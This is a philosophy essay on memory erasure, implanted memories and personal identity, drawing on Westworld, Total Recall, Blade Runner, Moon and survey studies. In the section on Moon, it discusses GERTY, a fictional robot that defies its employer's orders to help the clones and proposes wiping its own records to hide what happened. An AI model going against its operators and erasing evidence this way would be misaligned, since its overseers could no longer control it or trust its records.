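Dennett describes a case that separates forgetting from pain even more clearly. In a 1978 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, he imagines adding a second drug to curare, which paralyses patients without reducing their pain. The second drug does nothing for several hours, then erases all memory of those hours. A patient given both drugs would lie still during surgery, feel everything and wake up with no complaints. Dennett says most people would intuitively reject the mixture as a substitute for a general anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few people who said they would accept it, and he suspected that a philosophical theory linking pain to behaviour had misled them.

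Parts of this have happened in real medicine. A prominent anaesthesiologist told Dennett that when doctors thought a patient might have been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine, a drug that can cause amnesia, "to get us off the hook". Doctors also used to give scopolamine with a sedative or morphine during childbirth. In *Severance*, another self goes through the labour instead. *Inverse p-zombies*, a forum post, discusses people who appear unconscious but aren't. About 0.13 per cent of patients who have a general anaesthetic later recall being awake, but that figure can't include anyone who was awake and forgot.

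Conscious Entities (2013) sets out the opposing argument that once someone has forgotten a pain, their mind is in exactly the same state as if they had never felt it, so there is no difference left to worry about. But the pain still happened, and the present state of the person's mind can't change that. If a murderer destroyed every trace of his victim, including other people's memories of her, the world might look as if she had never lived, but he would still have killed her.

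Forgetting could prevent pain if it happened fast enough. Dennett mentions a theory that some anaesthetics work by making the brain forget each moment as it passes, so that it can't finish recognising the pain. The theory holds that unrecognised pain isn't pain. If this is right, suffering needs only a moment's memory, and a reset hours later comes too late to prevent it. Remembering a pain also isn't enough to make someone suffer again. Parfit could recall the worst three days of pain in his life, in 1979, without any distress.

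A surgeon using Dennett's mixture would at least be operating for the patient's good, an excuse Westworld's guests don't have. The park doesn't paralyse its hosts, because the guests pay to see how they react.

### Thousands of nights, or one life

Suppose, using invented figures, that guests attack Dolores for an hour on one night in three for thirty years. That would add up to about 3,650 hours, or five months of continuous terror. Someone who judges a life by adding up its moments has to count every hour in full, because each was just as bad whether or not she remembered it the next day.

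The resets might still reduce Dolores's total suffering, since they spare her nightmares and dread. Ford considers this a kindness, saying that much of consciousness is a weight and that the hosts are "free, here, under my control." But he compares a host who suffers and forgets only with one who suffers and remembers, and ignores the option of not attacking the host at all. The resets also make the next attack possible. If Dolores remembered the barn, she might hide, fight back or break down, and the park would struggle to send her there again. A reset does her no good if it spares her an hour of nightmares but allows another hour of terror.

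Someone who judges a life as a whole could instead conclude that pain which never becomes part of Dolores's story doesn't make her life worse. The Oxford commentary discusses a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp that seems to support this approach. The choice is between living a normal lifespan as the composer Joseph Haydn and living indefinitely as an oyster that feels only mild pleasure, like "floating very drunk in a warm bath". Anyone who judges a life by adding up its moments would have to prefer the oyster's if it lived long enough. The commentary argues that the human life is better because memory makes richer kinds of living possible.

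But if the oyster felt mild pain instead, its lack of memory would not make the pain acceptable. The value of a whole life seems to add to the value of its moments without cancelling it. Dolores has therefore had five months of terror and also thirty years in which she could never continue anything she had started, because the reset erases each day, even when no guest comes near her that night.

### Maeve's daughter

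About a year before the story begins, Maeve was a homesteader with a young daughter, who was also a host. The Man in Black killed them both. In the "Trace Decay" flashback, as Collider describes it, the technicians can't calm Maeve, who ignores their voice commands. When Ford tries to erase her memories, she begs to keep the pain because it is all she has left of her daughter. Before he can finish, she stabs herself in the throat with a scalpel. The park then gives her a new role in the saloon.

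Gizmodo Australia jokes that anyone in the series who says this line about pain is a host. Bernard says it about his dead son and Dolores about the people she has lost, so the programmers could have written it. But Favard notes that Arnold, who was human, says it too. The hosts may have inherited his words, but they could still mean them, as people in mourning often do when they use other people's words.

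Maeve probably doesn't value the pain for its own sake, but it comes with her memories of her daughter, and Ford would take both. She might have accepted blunting, which would have left her the facts, but Ford doesn't offer it. In the finale she asks Bernard to remove her memories of her daughter. According to Fetchland, he says that they have become part of her consciousness and that he can't destroy them without destroying a critical part of her. Her change of mind doesn't justify what Ford did, because a person can reasonably want to keep a grief one year and lose it the next. Marvin quotes the theologian Miroslav Volf, who wrote that forgetting is less our enemy than those who would take away our right to decide what to forget and when.

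Volf, who suffered months of psychological abuse by an officer in the Yugoslav army, argues that forgiveness depends on "remembering rightly", which means condemning the wrong truthfully while still seeing the wrongdoer as a human being. Marvin argues that altered memories make this much harder for the hosts. Ford has Bernard kill Theresa, his colleague and former lover, then erases his memories of the murder and the relationship. Bernard can't forgive himself or seek justice for a crime he doesn't know about. Dolores remembers fragments of the Man in Black's attacks, but she doesn't realize he is William, the young guest who loved her decades earlier. Marvin suggests that if Dolores had kept her whole history, she might have been able to forgive him instead of seeking revenge.

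She might just as easily have been angrier, since being hurt by someone who once claimed to love you can be worse. Maeve's story is also evidence against a simple link between altered memory and revenge. The park has wiped her memory too, but she refuses to join Dolores's war, saying that revenge is "just a different prayer at their altar". Marvin sees this as a step towards forgiveness, but Maeve may just want to find her daughter and be left alone, and she would have every right not to forgive.

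Marvin's argument works better as a point about who gets to decide. A victim can forgive, refuse to forgive or demand justice, but not if someone has erased her memory of the crime. Volf hopes that people will eventually stop calling their injuries to mind, but only after the world has been put right. The park makes Dolores forget so that a guest can hurt her again the next day.

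## Giving someone false memories: Total Recall, Blade Runner and Moon

Maeve starts to investigate her past because she finds drawings she can't explain, and *Voyager*'s Doctor does so because he finds a scar. Erasing memories leaves gaps that can make victims suspicious, but false memories fill those gaps. The victims in *Total Recall* (1990), *Blade Runner* (1982) and *Moon* (2009) think they already know where they came from, so they have little reason to investigate. They also act on their false memories. A man with no past might quit a miserable job, but one who remembers a wife and baby will keep working so that he can go home to them.

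Psychologists have produced a mild version of this effect in real people. Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, describe experiments in which researchers persuaded some adults that spoiled peach yoghurt had made them sick as children. A week later, in a seemingly unrelated taste test, those people ate less peach yoghurt.

### The man on the recording

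In *Total Recall*, Douglas Quaid is a construction worker in 2084 who keeps dreaming about Mars. He goes to Rekall, a company that sells memories of trips its customers never took, and orders one in which he is a secret agent on Mars. He turns violent before the technicians can finish, apparently because he really was an agent and somebody has hidden this from him. His wife, Lori, then attacks him. Movie Mistakes' *Total Recall* quotes her telling him that his old identity is gone and that "I was written in as your wife so I could watch you."

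Quaid then receives a recording of a man named Hauser, who has Quaid's face and says, "You are not you. You are me." Hauser claims that he used to work for Cohaagen, the tyrant who runs Mars, but changed sides. Quaid goes to Mars and finds the rebels, but Cohaagen's men follow him and kill most of the group. Cohaagen reveals that Hauser never changed sides. Some of the rebels are psychic and would have detected an ordinary spy, so Hauser volunteered to become somebody who sincerely wanted to help them. In his last recording, according to TV Tropes' *Total Recall (1990)*, Hauser is still friendly and apologises for needing his body back.

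Hauser can argue that he should get the body back because he had it first and gave it up only for one job, like a man who lends a stranger his house for the summer. But the stranger can live somewhere else, whereas restoring Hauser would erase Quaid. Hauser also needed Quaid to have convictions of his own, or the psychics would have detected the deception. Hauser volunteered to be replaced by a man who cared about the rebels, so he can hardly complain that this man won't help to kill them.

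If Hauser and Quaid are the same man, as an animalist would say, Hauser's request is a kind of advance consent. Quaid can withdraw it because he is awake, competent and now knows the facts. Quaid therefore has the better claim on either view. His claim is also stronger than that of Dr Saunders, the *Dollhouse* imprint who refuses to give up her body, because Hauser knew what he was volunteering for, while the woman Saunders replaced may have signed under pressure.

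It would be harder to choose between Quaid and the man he used to be if that first man had never volunteered. In David Cronenberg's script for an earlier version of the film, Quaid turns out to be a minor government worker whom Cohaagen has used to impersonate a dictator. Suppose this man had a family and doctors could restore his memories. Neither he nor Quaid would have agreed to anything, and it would seem arbitrary to let Quaid keep the body just because he was the one awake. The fairest solution might be to add the old memories to Quaid's, so that one man remembered both lives, as Petey does in *Severance*. Cohaagen never offers this to Quaid, who would then know too much and still oppose him.

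Audiences probably side with Quaid for simpler reasons. They have followed him from the start, while they know Hauser only from recordings, and Hauser works for a man who cuts off a whole district's air. The Los Angeles Times (1990) said the film made its star, Arnold Schwarzenegger, "attractively vulnerable", but complained that people who had known him on Mars as Hauser call him Quaid. If Hauser had been a decent policeman infiltrating a gang of murderers, with children waiting at home, many viewers would want him back, even though Quaid would have just as much to lose.

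*Total Recall* leaves open whether Hauser exists. A doctor from Rekall tells Quaid that he is still in the company's chair, trapped in the fantasy he ordered. Quaid sees the doctor sweating, decides that he is real and therefore lying, and shoots him. If the doctor was telling the truth, Quaid has spent a short time in something like Nozick's experience machine, and there is no Hauser to dispute his claim to his body.

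### A spider outside somebody's window

In *Blade Runner*, Rachael works for the Tyrell Corporation, which makes bioengineered people called replicants. She believes she is human until Rick Deckard, whose job is killing escaped replicants, describes some of her private childhood memories to her, including a spider outside her window. The memories belong to the niece of Tyrell, the company's head. Tyrell says that a past gives replicants "a cushion or pillow for their emotions", which makes them easier to control.

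Rachael's memory of the spider is a quasi-memory, rather than an ordinary memory or a delusion. In "Persons and Their Pasts", the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1970) observed that people can remember an event only if they experienced it, or knew of it in some other direct way, when it happened. He called this the "previous awareness condition". Quasi-memory drops that condition, so a person can remember from the inside what somebody else did. Richard Lee's *q-Memory (Parfit)* lists Parfit's three requirements for a quasi-memory: the person has a belief about a past experience that seems like a memory, somebody did have that experience, and the belief depends on the experience in the same way that a memory would.

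Rachael appears to meet all three. IAI's *Who Is Rachael?* points out that the niece never told anyone about the spider, so the memory could only have come from the niece's own mind. By contrast, suppose someone watches footage of a politician's speech so obsessively that he seems to remember giving it. Even if his impression matches the politician's memory perfectly, it isn't a quasi-memory, because he built it from the footage and his imagination.

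This separates the memories in these films into three kinds. Quaid's memory of marrying Lori is false, because the wedding never happened. Rachael's memory of the spider is borrowed, because it records a real event in another person's life. The clones in *Moon* have copied memories of most of one man's past, in bodies just like his.

Someone given another person's memory can remember an experience accurately but wrongly believe it was their own, a mistake that ordinary memory doesn't allow. Shoemaker compares remembering "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached" with remembering "I shouted" it. Someone with the first memory may have seen a man who only looked like John. Someone with the second may have misremembered the whole scene, but if he accurately remembers doing the shouting, he can't be wrong about who did it. Rachael can be wrong about who watched the spider, because a girl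 really did watch it but that girl wasn't Rachael.

Borrowed memories don't have to deceive anyone. Parfit imagined a woman called Jane who agrees to receive copies of a man's memories of Venice. She wakes up seeming to remember pigeons in a square and a white church against a thundercloud, but she knows where the memories came from. A person may even have a memory without feeling that it is their own, since researchers have described a patient who remembered his past accurately but lacked this feeling. Tyrell had to make Rachael feel that the childhood was hers, because a stranger's childhood would do little to cushion her emotions.

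Rebecca Roache reports that John McDowell, Quassim Cassam and David Wiggins object that Parfit's version of quasi-memory depends on the ordinary idea of memory, and so can't replace it in a theory of identity. She accepts this, but argues that a weaker version is enough to support Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters in survival.

Marya Schechtman's objection matters more for Rachael. Schechtman thinks that what a memory means depends partly on the mind around it, so moving it to another mind loses something. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that cases of amnesia and multiple personality cast doubt on her view. Even if she is right, the loss should be much smaller for a clone who receives nearly all of someone's memories than for someone who receives only a memory of watching a spider one summer.

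### The wooden horse

In *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), the designer Ana Stelline creates childhood memories for replicants. K, a replicant who hunts other replicants, knows that his own childhood is artificial. He remembers hiding a wooden horse from other children, and then he finds the horse where he remembers leaving it. When Stelline confirms that somebody lived through this memory, K concludes that he is the lost child of Deckard and Rachael. In fact Stelline is their child, and the memory is hers.

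*A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006), also by Roache, argues that a person who has a quasi-memory of doing something can infer that somebody did it, but needs further evidence to know who. K's mistake is to assume without that evidence that the memory is his own, which is understandable because he wants to have been born rather than made. The memory did little to mislead him until he learned that the event in it really happened, and he then came to believe it was part of his own past.

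Roy Batty, the leader of the escaped replicants in the first film, has no such confusion about his past. As he dies, he tells Deckard about seeing attack ships on fire near Orion and says that these moments will be lost "like tears in rain". Savulescu, in *Blade Runner 2049, Parfit and Identity*, finds him more human than the film's humans. Batty knows what he is, and those memories are his own, but Tyrell's company designed him to serve as a slave and die after four years. He is wronged even though he isn't deceived, which suggests that deception is not the main thing wrong with how the company treats replicants.

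### Three years on the far side of the Moon

In *Moon*, Sam Bell runs a mine on the far side of the Moon, with a robot called GERTY for company. He has two weeks left on a three-year contract and longs to go home to his wife, Tess, and their small daughter, Eve. When he crashes his rover, GERTY wakes another Sam, who sneaks outside and finds the first one alive in the wreck. Each insists that the other is a clone. GERTY eventually admits that they both are, and that their memories of the family are "uploaded, edited memories of the original Sam Bell" (quoted in Dirks, *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*).

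The employer, Lunar Industries, stores hundreds of clones beneath the base. It has GERTY tell each new clone that an accident has left him with slight brain damage, to account for anything he can't remember. It jams live communication with Earth and plays him old messages from Tess. After three years, when his body is failing, he climbs into a pod that he thinks will take him home, and it burns him to death.

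Lunar owes the clones at least the truth, medical care, their wages and passage to Earth. It told each clone that the contract was his and accepted his work on those terms, so it can't refuse to pay him on the grounds that only the original Sam signed it. Savulescu uses the word "clonism" for treating clones of existing people worse than everyone else, and argues that a being's origins don't affect its moral status. At the end of the film, after the younger Sam has reached Earth and testified against Lunar, a radio host says that he is either a "wacko" or an illegal immigrant and should be locked up.

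Lunar can't give Sam the family it promised him. When the older Sam gets a call through to Earth, Eve, now fifteen, answers and tells him that her mother died years ago. He hangs up and weeps when she calls to her father, the original Sam.

Sam is not mistaken to grieve, because Tess was a real woman and his memories of her came from a man who knew her well. Quaid's love for Lori had much less basis, since she was acting and their past together was invented. But Tess never knew Sam's clone existed, and Eve already has a father, who is genetically the clone's twin. A kind family might welcome the clone as a long-lost uncle, but he couldn't insist that they accept him, however clearly he remembers holding Eve as a baby.

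*Philosophy at the Movies* (2011) suggests a happier interpretation of *Moon*. Viewers may be meant to think that the real Sam is the whole collection of clones, so the older one survives when the younger one reaches Earth. The blog compares this to a view held by the philosopher Mark Johnston. It also reports that the director, Duncan Jones, who had studied philosophy, denied any academic purpose and said the film was about long-distance relationships.

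The two Sams quarrel, fight and play each other at ping-pong, so they don't behave like parts of one person. The Solute's *The Alien History of THE MARTIAN* seems closer to the truth when it calls each "a character in his own right". The older Sam may be glad that someone with his memories will see Earth, and Parfit would say he has good reason to be. But he wanted to go home himself, and he dies in the wrecked rover.

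### GERTY offers to forget

A rescue team is on its way to the base and will kill both Sams if it finds them together. The younger one persuades GERTY to prepare a third clone, whom he plans to leave in the crashed rover as a decoy. He would be using the new clone much as Lunar has used them all. The older Sam, who knows he is dying, takes the new clone's place in the rover.

GERTY still has a record of everything that has happened, so it suggests that Sam wipe the record from its memory and restart it. GERTY offers to forget in order to protect Sam, whereas *Voyager*'s Doctor begs to forget because he is in pain. Film Obsessive calls GERTY's offer a sacrifice. Christianity Today holds that GERTY, unlike Sam, is ultimately a tool, because robots exist to serve human beings.

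That is a weak way to distinguish them, since Lunar made Sam to serve human beings too. A better reason for doubt is that GERTY may only be following its instructions. When the older Sam asks why it gave him a password the company wanted kept from him, it replies, "Helping you is what I do." A machine ordered both to obey Lunar and to help Sam has to break one order when they conflict, and its choice doesn't prove that it cares. But GERTY proposes the wipe itself and understands what the record would reveal. If it can consent at all, it consents to the wipe, which erases only a short stretch of its memory.

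Restarting GERTY may harm the new clone. GERTY won't remember having taken the Sams' side, so it will presumably tell him that he has had an accident and that Tess is waiting. But before he leaves, the younger Sam programmes a mining machine to smash the jamming antenna, which gives the new clone a chance to learn the truth from Earth. A hidden note would have been quicker, but the rescue team might have found it.

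### Deception, a lost self or a stolen life

Most of what is wrong with Rachael's implanted memories is that Tyrell deceived her about them. She had no earlier self to lose, and Tyrell's niece, whose memories were copied, presumably kept her own. If Tyrell had told Rachael on her first day that he was giving her his niece's childhood memories to help her get started, she would have been in roughly Jane's position. She could still object to the company owning her, as Batty does. The niece might also object, since Tyrell copied things she had never told anyone and evidently let Deckard read them.

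Honesty would have helped the government worker in Cronenberg's script much less. Even if Cohaagen had told the new man everything as soon as he woke, the man he used to be would still have lost his life and his family. Hauser loses as much, but he has no complaint because he volunteered.

*Moon* has no lost self either, because the original Sam went home with his memories intact. Lunar does more harm to the clones by taking away their futures than by deceiving them. Suppose it told every clone the truth, but still kept him on the base and killed him after three years. This would be almost as bad as what it does in the film. Now suppose it told him the usual lies, but kept him healthy, paid him and flew him home. He would find another man living in his house, which would be a terrible shock, but he would have decades to recover.

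However, the deception makes the theft easy. Lunar needs no guards, because Sam stays at work for Tess's sake and climbs into the incinerator by himself. A prisoner in chains at least knows who his enemy is and can wait for a chance to escape, but Sam thinks he is acting entirely for his own reasons. Controlling him through his love for his family, without his knowledge, is a distinct wrong that erasure alone doesn't usually involve.

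Nash and colleagues ran two studies of what people think of deception that may do some good and doesn't take away anyone's life or former self. In the first, 758 American and British adults imagined being dangerously obese and losing weight with the help of a therapist's treatment. In this scenario, the therapist admitted months later to having planted false childhood memories, either of loving vegetables such as asparagus or of getting sick on foods such as ice cream. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the treatment an average of 3.93 for whether it would be acceptable to use on them, 3.78 for use on other people, and just under 3.5 for whether it was moral and whether it was ethical.

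The answers behind these averages were sharply divided. The most common answer was the lowest possible score, but a sizeable minority gave the highest. British participants were somewhat more favourable than Americans, and men somewhat more than women. Neither reading about the damage obesity does to society nor wanting more control over one's own life made a reliable difference, although the researchers had expected people who wanted more control to object more.

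The second study asked 120 people from each country to explain their views. Thirty-seven per cent feared bad consequences. Thirty-two per cent said good results couldn't justify the method, while 36 per cent said they could. Only 10 per cent gave the lack of consent as a reason against the therapy, but 23 per cent said informed consent would make it more acceptable. When the researchers asked about never telling the patient, 23 per cent thought this would make the therapy worse and 7 per cent thought it would make it better, some because the truth might undo the patient's progress.

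People therefore disagree about deception alone, which fits the idea that Lunar's worst offence is taking the clones' lives. But a false memory of asparagus is minor compared with a false marriage, and the therapist eventually confessed, so the studies can't show how people would judge Tyrell. In the first study, participants were slightly more willing to accept happy false memories than unhappy ones. Tyrell and Lunar rely on happy ones, because a replicant or clone who remembers a loving family is easier to control.

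## Does losing memories make someone a different person?

In *Total Recall*, Hauser tells Quaid "You are not you" because Quaid no longer has the right memories. In *Dollhouse*, Dr Saunders won't let Topher put the original woman's mind back in her body, because Saunders thinks she herself would die. Both characters assume that a person goes wherever their memories go, as do most people who call a full wipe a death. There are good arguments against this view, and experiments suggest that ordinary people don't fully share it.

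### What the brave officer proves

In his best-known objection to Locke, Reid describes a general who remembers being an officer but has forgotten robbing an orchard as a boy, which he still remembered when he was an officer. The case produces a contradiction only if remembering an event is both sufficient and necessary for being the person who lived through it. A follower of Locke can avoid the contradiction by denying that memory is necessary. Early Modern Texts publishes Reid's chapter in modernised English, and its editor thinks Locke may never have held that it was. On this reading, Locke meant only that memory is sufficient, and assumed that if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, the general is the boy.

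Reid's story is therefore a weaker objection to the idea that a full wipe kills. After a full wipe, there is no officer to link the general to the boy, because nobody remembers being anyone who remembered the past. Someone could agree with Reid about the general and still think that a full wipe ends a person.

Reid's deeper objection was that Locke had confused the evidence that a person did something with what makes him the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes him as writing, "I might have done it, though I did not remember it." He also pointed out that he knew who had given birth to him without remembering the event. On this view, C-3PO is still the droid who belonged to Padmé, even though Organa's order destroys his own evidence of it.

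This works only if something other than memory survives the wipe. Reid believed that each self is an immaterial thing without parts, and that nobody can explain its identity in simpler terms. If he is right, a memory wipe never ends a person's existence, but we can't tell from his theory whether a droid has such a self. People who don't believe in immaterial selves need something else that survives the wipe, and the obvious candidate is the body, or at least the brain.

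### One operation, told twice

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, makes a case that personal identity depends on the body by telling the same story in two ways. In the first, two people enter a machine that transfers the information in each brain to the other. Beforehand, the experimenter tells them that one of the people who come out will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each to choose, selfishly, which body should get the money and which should be tortured.

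Suppose the first man asks for the money to go to the second man's body, but the experimenter tortures that body and gives the money to the other. The person in the second man's body will remember making the request and complain that it was ignored. The person in the first man's body will remember being the second man and be delighted with the money. It seems natural to say that the two men have swapped bodies, and that the first man chose wisely but had bad luck. It seems just as natural to say they have swapped if the second man took part to escape dreadful memories, because the person in the first man's body will say, with disappointment, that he still has them.

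In the second telling, a man who has you in his power says that he is going to torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning, which is no comfort, since people do suffer things they had forgotten were coming. Williams then describes six things the man might do to you before the torture:

1. He erases all your memories.
2. He erases them and also changes your character.
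3. He changes your character and gives you memories of an invented life.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person.
5. He gets them by copying that person's brain, which he leaves as it was.
6. He also puts your memories and character into the other person.

Almost anyone would be afraid in the first case, because a person could wake up after an accident with no memory and in great pain. The later cases seem no less frightening. Williams says that if he expected to go mad and believe he was George IV, he would dread the madness as well as the torture. But the sixth case is the same body swap, described from one person's side. It differs from the fifth only in what happens to someone else, and it is hard to see how that could spare you any pain.

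The person left in your old body is exactly the same in the fifth case as in the sixth. If you have moved to the other body in the sixth case, and so needn't fear for the old one, then the person in the old body isn't you in the fifth case either. You must have disappeared at some earlier step. Perhaps there is no sharp line, and some cases are borderline. Williams replies that this may satisfy an onlooker but is useless to the prisoner, who can't half expect a pain. He admits that he finds the puzzle "rather disturbing" and suggests, without much confidence, that a selfish person should bet on staying with the body.

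Parfit answered with a longer series of changes. He imagined surgeons gradually replacing his cells and altering his mind until the person on the table was a copy of Greta Garbo. No single step seems big enough to end his existence, yet he clearly no longer exists at the end. So if someone remains afraid of what will happen to them as each small change is added, that is weak evidence that they would survive all the changes.

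Parfit's reply is weaker against the first case, a plain full wipe, and many of these stories go no further than that. That case also suggests a test for *Severance*. Suppose Lumon told Helena that tomorrow a technician would give Helly severe electric shocks that left no mark. If Helena felt pity, she might think of Helly as another woman. If she felt afraid for herself, she would have trouble explaining why, having told Helly that only one of them is a person. Her fear would show that she doesn't fully believe this excuse, though it wouldn't prove that they are the same woman.

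Williams found that imagining the operation in the first person favours the view that a person goes with the body, while imagining it in the third person favours the view that a person goes with the mind, as Ninan (2021) explains in *Williams on the self and the future*. One might expect the reverse, since imagining a case from the inside would seem to draw attention to the mind. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* sets out the worry that people who accept both verdicts contradict themselves, and that a bias may be responsible. At the least, one person's reaction to one version of a story is weak evidence.

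### Asking the public about Jim

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident in 2049. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stored tissue. Each participant read one of five endings and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was "still Jim". The average was 2.3 when he was unchanged after surgery, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 both when he had lost all his memories and when he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

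The midpoint of the scale was 4, so people who read that Jim remembered nothing from before the accident still leaned slightly towards calling him Jim. Only the loss of his conscience moved the average to the other side of the midpoint. When the researchers asked for reasons, 61 per cent of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality is what gives a person his identity, while 34 per cent of those who read about the amnesia said the same of memory.

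In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 60.7 for moral traits and 39.2 for memories. The memory average understates how important participants thought memory was, because it includes knowing how to ride a bike (20.4) and memories of commuting to work (21.7). Cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4. Traumatic memories scored 65.5, slightly more than empathy for other people's suffering (64.3). The three items about past events average about 47.

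Stories usually erase memories of a lover, a massacre or a dead patient rather than a commute, so the higher scores are a better guide to what these characters lose. Participants also gave a score of 69.0 to losing the ability to recognise loved ones, but only 18.9 to losing the ability to recognise celebrities. If Zlatko's machine finishes wiping Kara's memory, she likewise no longer knows who Alice is. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly because of the relationships they support.

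The same two researchers then studied real cases of such changes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, they recruited 248 relatives, mostly spouses or partners, of patients with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease affects memory and thinking, frontotemporal dementia can also change moral behaviour, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel the patient was no longer the same person, and relatives of patients with ALS the least. Changes in moral traits explained most of this. Loss of language made some difference, but amnesia made almost none.

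This is better evidence than a story about the year 2049, but it records only how the change looked from outside. A husband still remembers the wedding even if his wife doesn't, so he may find it easier than she does to see her as the same person. Strohminger and Nichols raised this possibility in 2014, when they wrote that people who lost their memories might feel "unmoored" in a way their friends didn't notice. Later studies found that moral changes matter most even when people think about themselves, but the participants were only imagining amnesia, which is very different from having it.

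The basic result has held up well. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the 2014 research and added comparisons with ideology and religion. Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, report the same pattern among children aged eight to ten and Buddhist monks in India. The only exception they know of is psychopaths.

Why morality comes first is less clear. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes that a change disrupts identity when people think many of the person's other features depend on what changed. One participant in the first Jim study reasoned this way, saying that without anything he had learned growing up, Jim would have a different character and so be a different person. Someone who believes this should see a full wipe as a greater threat to identity than someone who thinks character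 would survive it.

### Changed, or somebody else?

These results may be about similarity rather than identity. In *Nothing Personal*, Starmans and Bloom (2018) argue that many such experiments fail to separate the two. If Jim loses his conscience, his friends may well say he is a different person, but nobody thinks his debts have disappeared or that he needs a new passport. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that people do treat moral goodness as what defines a person, so that eliminating it eliminates the person.

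This is hard to settle in English because "the same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Lithuanian has two phrases that can keep these meanings apart, which Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016) used in *Folk concepts of person and identity*. They explained the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls are *toks pats* (exactly alike) but not *tas pats* (one and the same ball). If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer *toks pats* as before, but it is still *tas pats*. Once participants had this distinction, they were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

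Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, found a way to ask the question in English. They gave a new group Jim's story and asked again whether he was still Jim, but they also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors. Ratings of "still Jim" again varied with what he had lost, although this time the difference between losing memory and losing conscience was too small to be reliable. The count hardly varied, and about nine in ten participants counted one person even when Jim had lost every memory. The researchers got a similar count for a story about a kind railway worker who became cruel after an iron spike went through his head.

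This strongly supports Starmans and Bloom, though a defender of Locke could reply that he distinguished the man from the person, and that "people" in everyday speech usually means human beings. Someone could count one human being in the story and still think that a different person, in Locke's sense, had woken up after surgery. The question has another flaw, since 14 per cent counted two people even when Jim hadn't changed. Still, anyone who thinks the public agrees with Locke has to explain why so few respondents counted two.

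In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to answer the objection by asking people what they would do. They had 290 people imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them (the "partner"). In one version both patients then lost their memories, and in another both lost their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was really their partner. They then learned that both would die without an injection and that there was only enough for one.

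The researchers reasoned that people owe special duties to a partner because of who the partner is. If a partner who loses their conscience changes but remains the same person, those duties should remain too. But participants were more likely to save neither patient when both had lost their consciences than when both had lost their memories.

But a simpler explanation is that participants may not have wanted to save the patients in that version, who feel nothing when the scientist threatens to torture the people they used to love. A father could refuse to hide a son who had become a murderer without doubting that he was his son. The result for memory is easier to interpret. Losing it made no reliable difference to how many people would save neither patient, and most participants in every version chose the patient with their partner's brain.

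| What the patient lost | "Still Jim", Strohminger and Nichols (higher means less agreement) | "Still Jim", Schwenkler and colleagues | Counted one person, Schwenkler and colleagues | Said the partner's brain was the partner, Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% | 76% |
| All memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% | 63% |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% | 51% |

### A droid, a host and an innie

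C-3PO closely resembles Jim in the amnesia version, because he loses his past but stays fussy and well-meaning. Going by these studies, most people would say that he is still C-3PO. They may be right, but his character can't be the whole reason. If a factory made a second droid with the same anxious manner, nobody would think that it was C-3PO too. Everett and his co-authors doubt that anyone can fully separate similarity from identity, because theories of psychological continuity depend on how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are connected. But the second droid would be similar to C-3PO without being connected to him. If C-3PO survives his wipe, it is because the same machine, with the same working mind, continues through it.

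*Westworld* has such a case. After Dolores's father malfunctions in the first episode, the park retires him and gives his name and role to another host. The next morning Dolores greets the new man on the porch. He plays the part just as warmly, but viewers can see that he is somebody else. Dolores seems to be the same host from one day to the next, although she remembers no more of yesterday than he does. Most viewers apparently judge by her body, as Williams would. She also has a hidden mental link to her past, because her old memories stay in her mind until new ones overwrite them.

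A wipe looks more like a death when the character's loyalties go too. In the television series, Murderbot points a weapon at a friend after the company wipes its memory, and a critic calls it gone. C-3PO loses at least as much of his past, but he never turns on R2-D2. This difference fits the finding that people care most about moral change, but it is a poor reason to think that Murderbot died and C-3PO didn't. Murderbot's new governor module punishes disobedience, so its behaviour that day is weak evidence about its character.

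Helly and Helena are a harder case. Helly is brave and kind to her colleagues, while Helena is ruthless, so people who judge identity by moral character will tend to see two women. The two Marks are more alike and may seem more like one man, but the chip has divided both brains in the same way. Even if Helena became kinder, Helly would lose just as much when Lumon stopped waking her. If viewers are sure that Helly is a separate person but less sure about Mark, some of their certainty probably comes from disliking Helena.

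None of these experiments directly tests a split in memory like the one in *Severance*. Jim's old memories are gone for good, whereas an innie and an outie each have their own memories and can argue with each other by camcorder. People who count one person in Jim's story might well count two in Mark's. Researchers could easily check this by showing them the two Marks' messages and asking how many people are speaking.

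### What a vote could settle

Surveys suggest that most people don't regard a full memory wipe as a death, at least when they read about someone who thinks and acts as before. Surveys can also show that a question is ambiguous, as the Lithuanian study did, and may reveal that people care about more than one thing. Urminsky and Bartels think that most people don't usually consider only numerical identity, and give the example of an elderly relative in decline. A daughter can be certain that the woman in the bed is her mother and also feel that she has lost her, without contradicting herself.

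A survey can't show that the majority is right, since most people once thought that whales were fish. But Locke thought of "person" as a term people invented for deciding who should answer for what, and public opinion has some authority on questions of that kind. If Lumon's workers sued for unpaid wages, a court would need a rule about whether an innie and an outie were one employee or two, and it could reasonably choose one that most people found natural.

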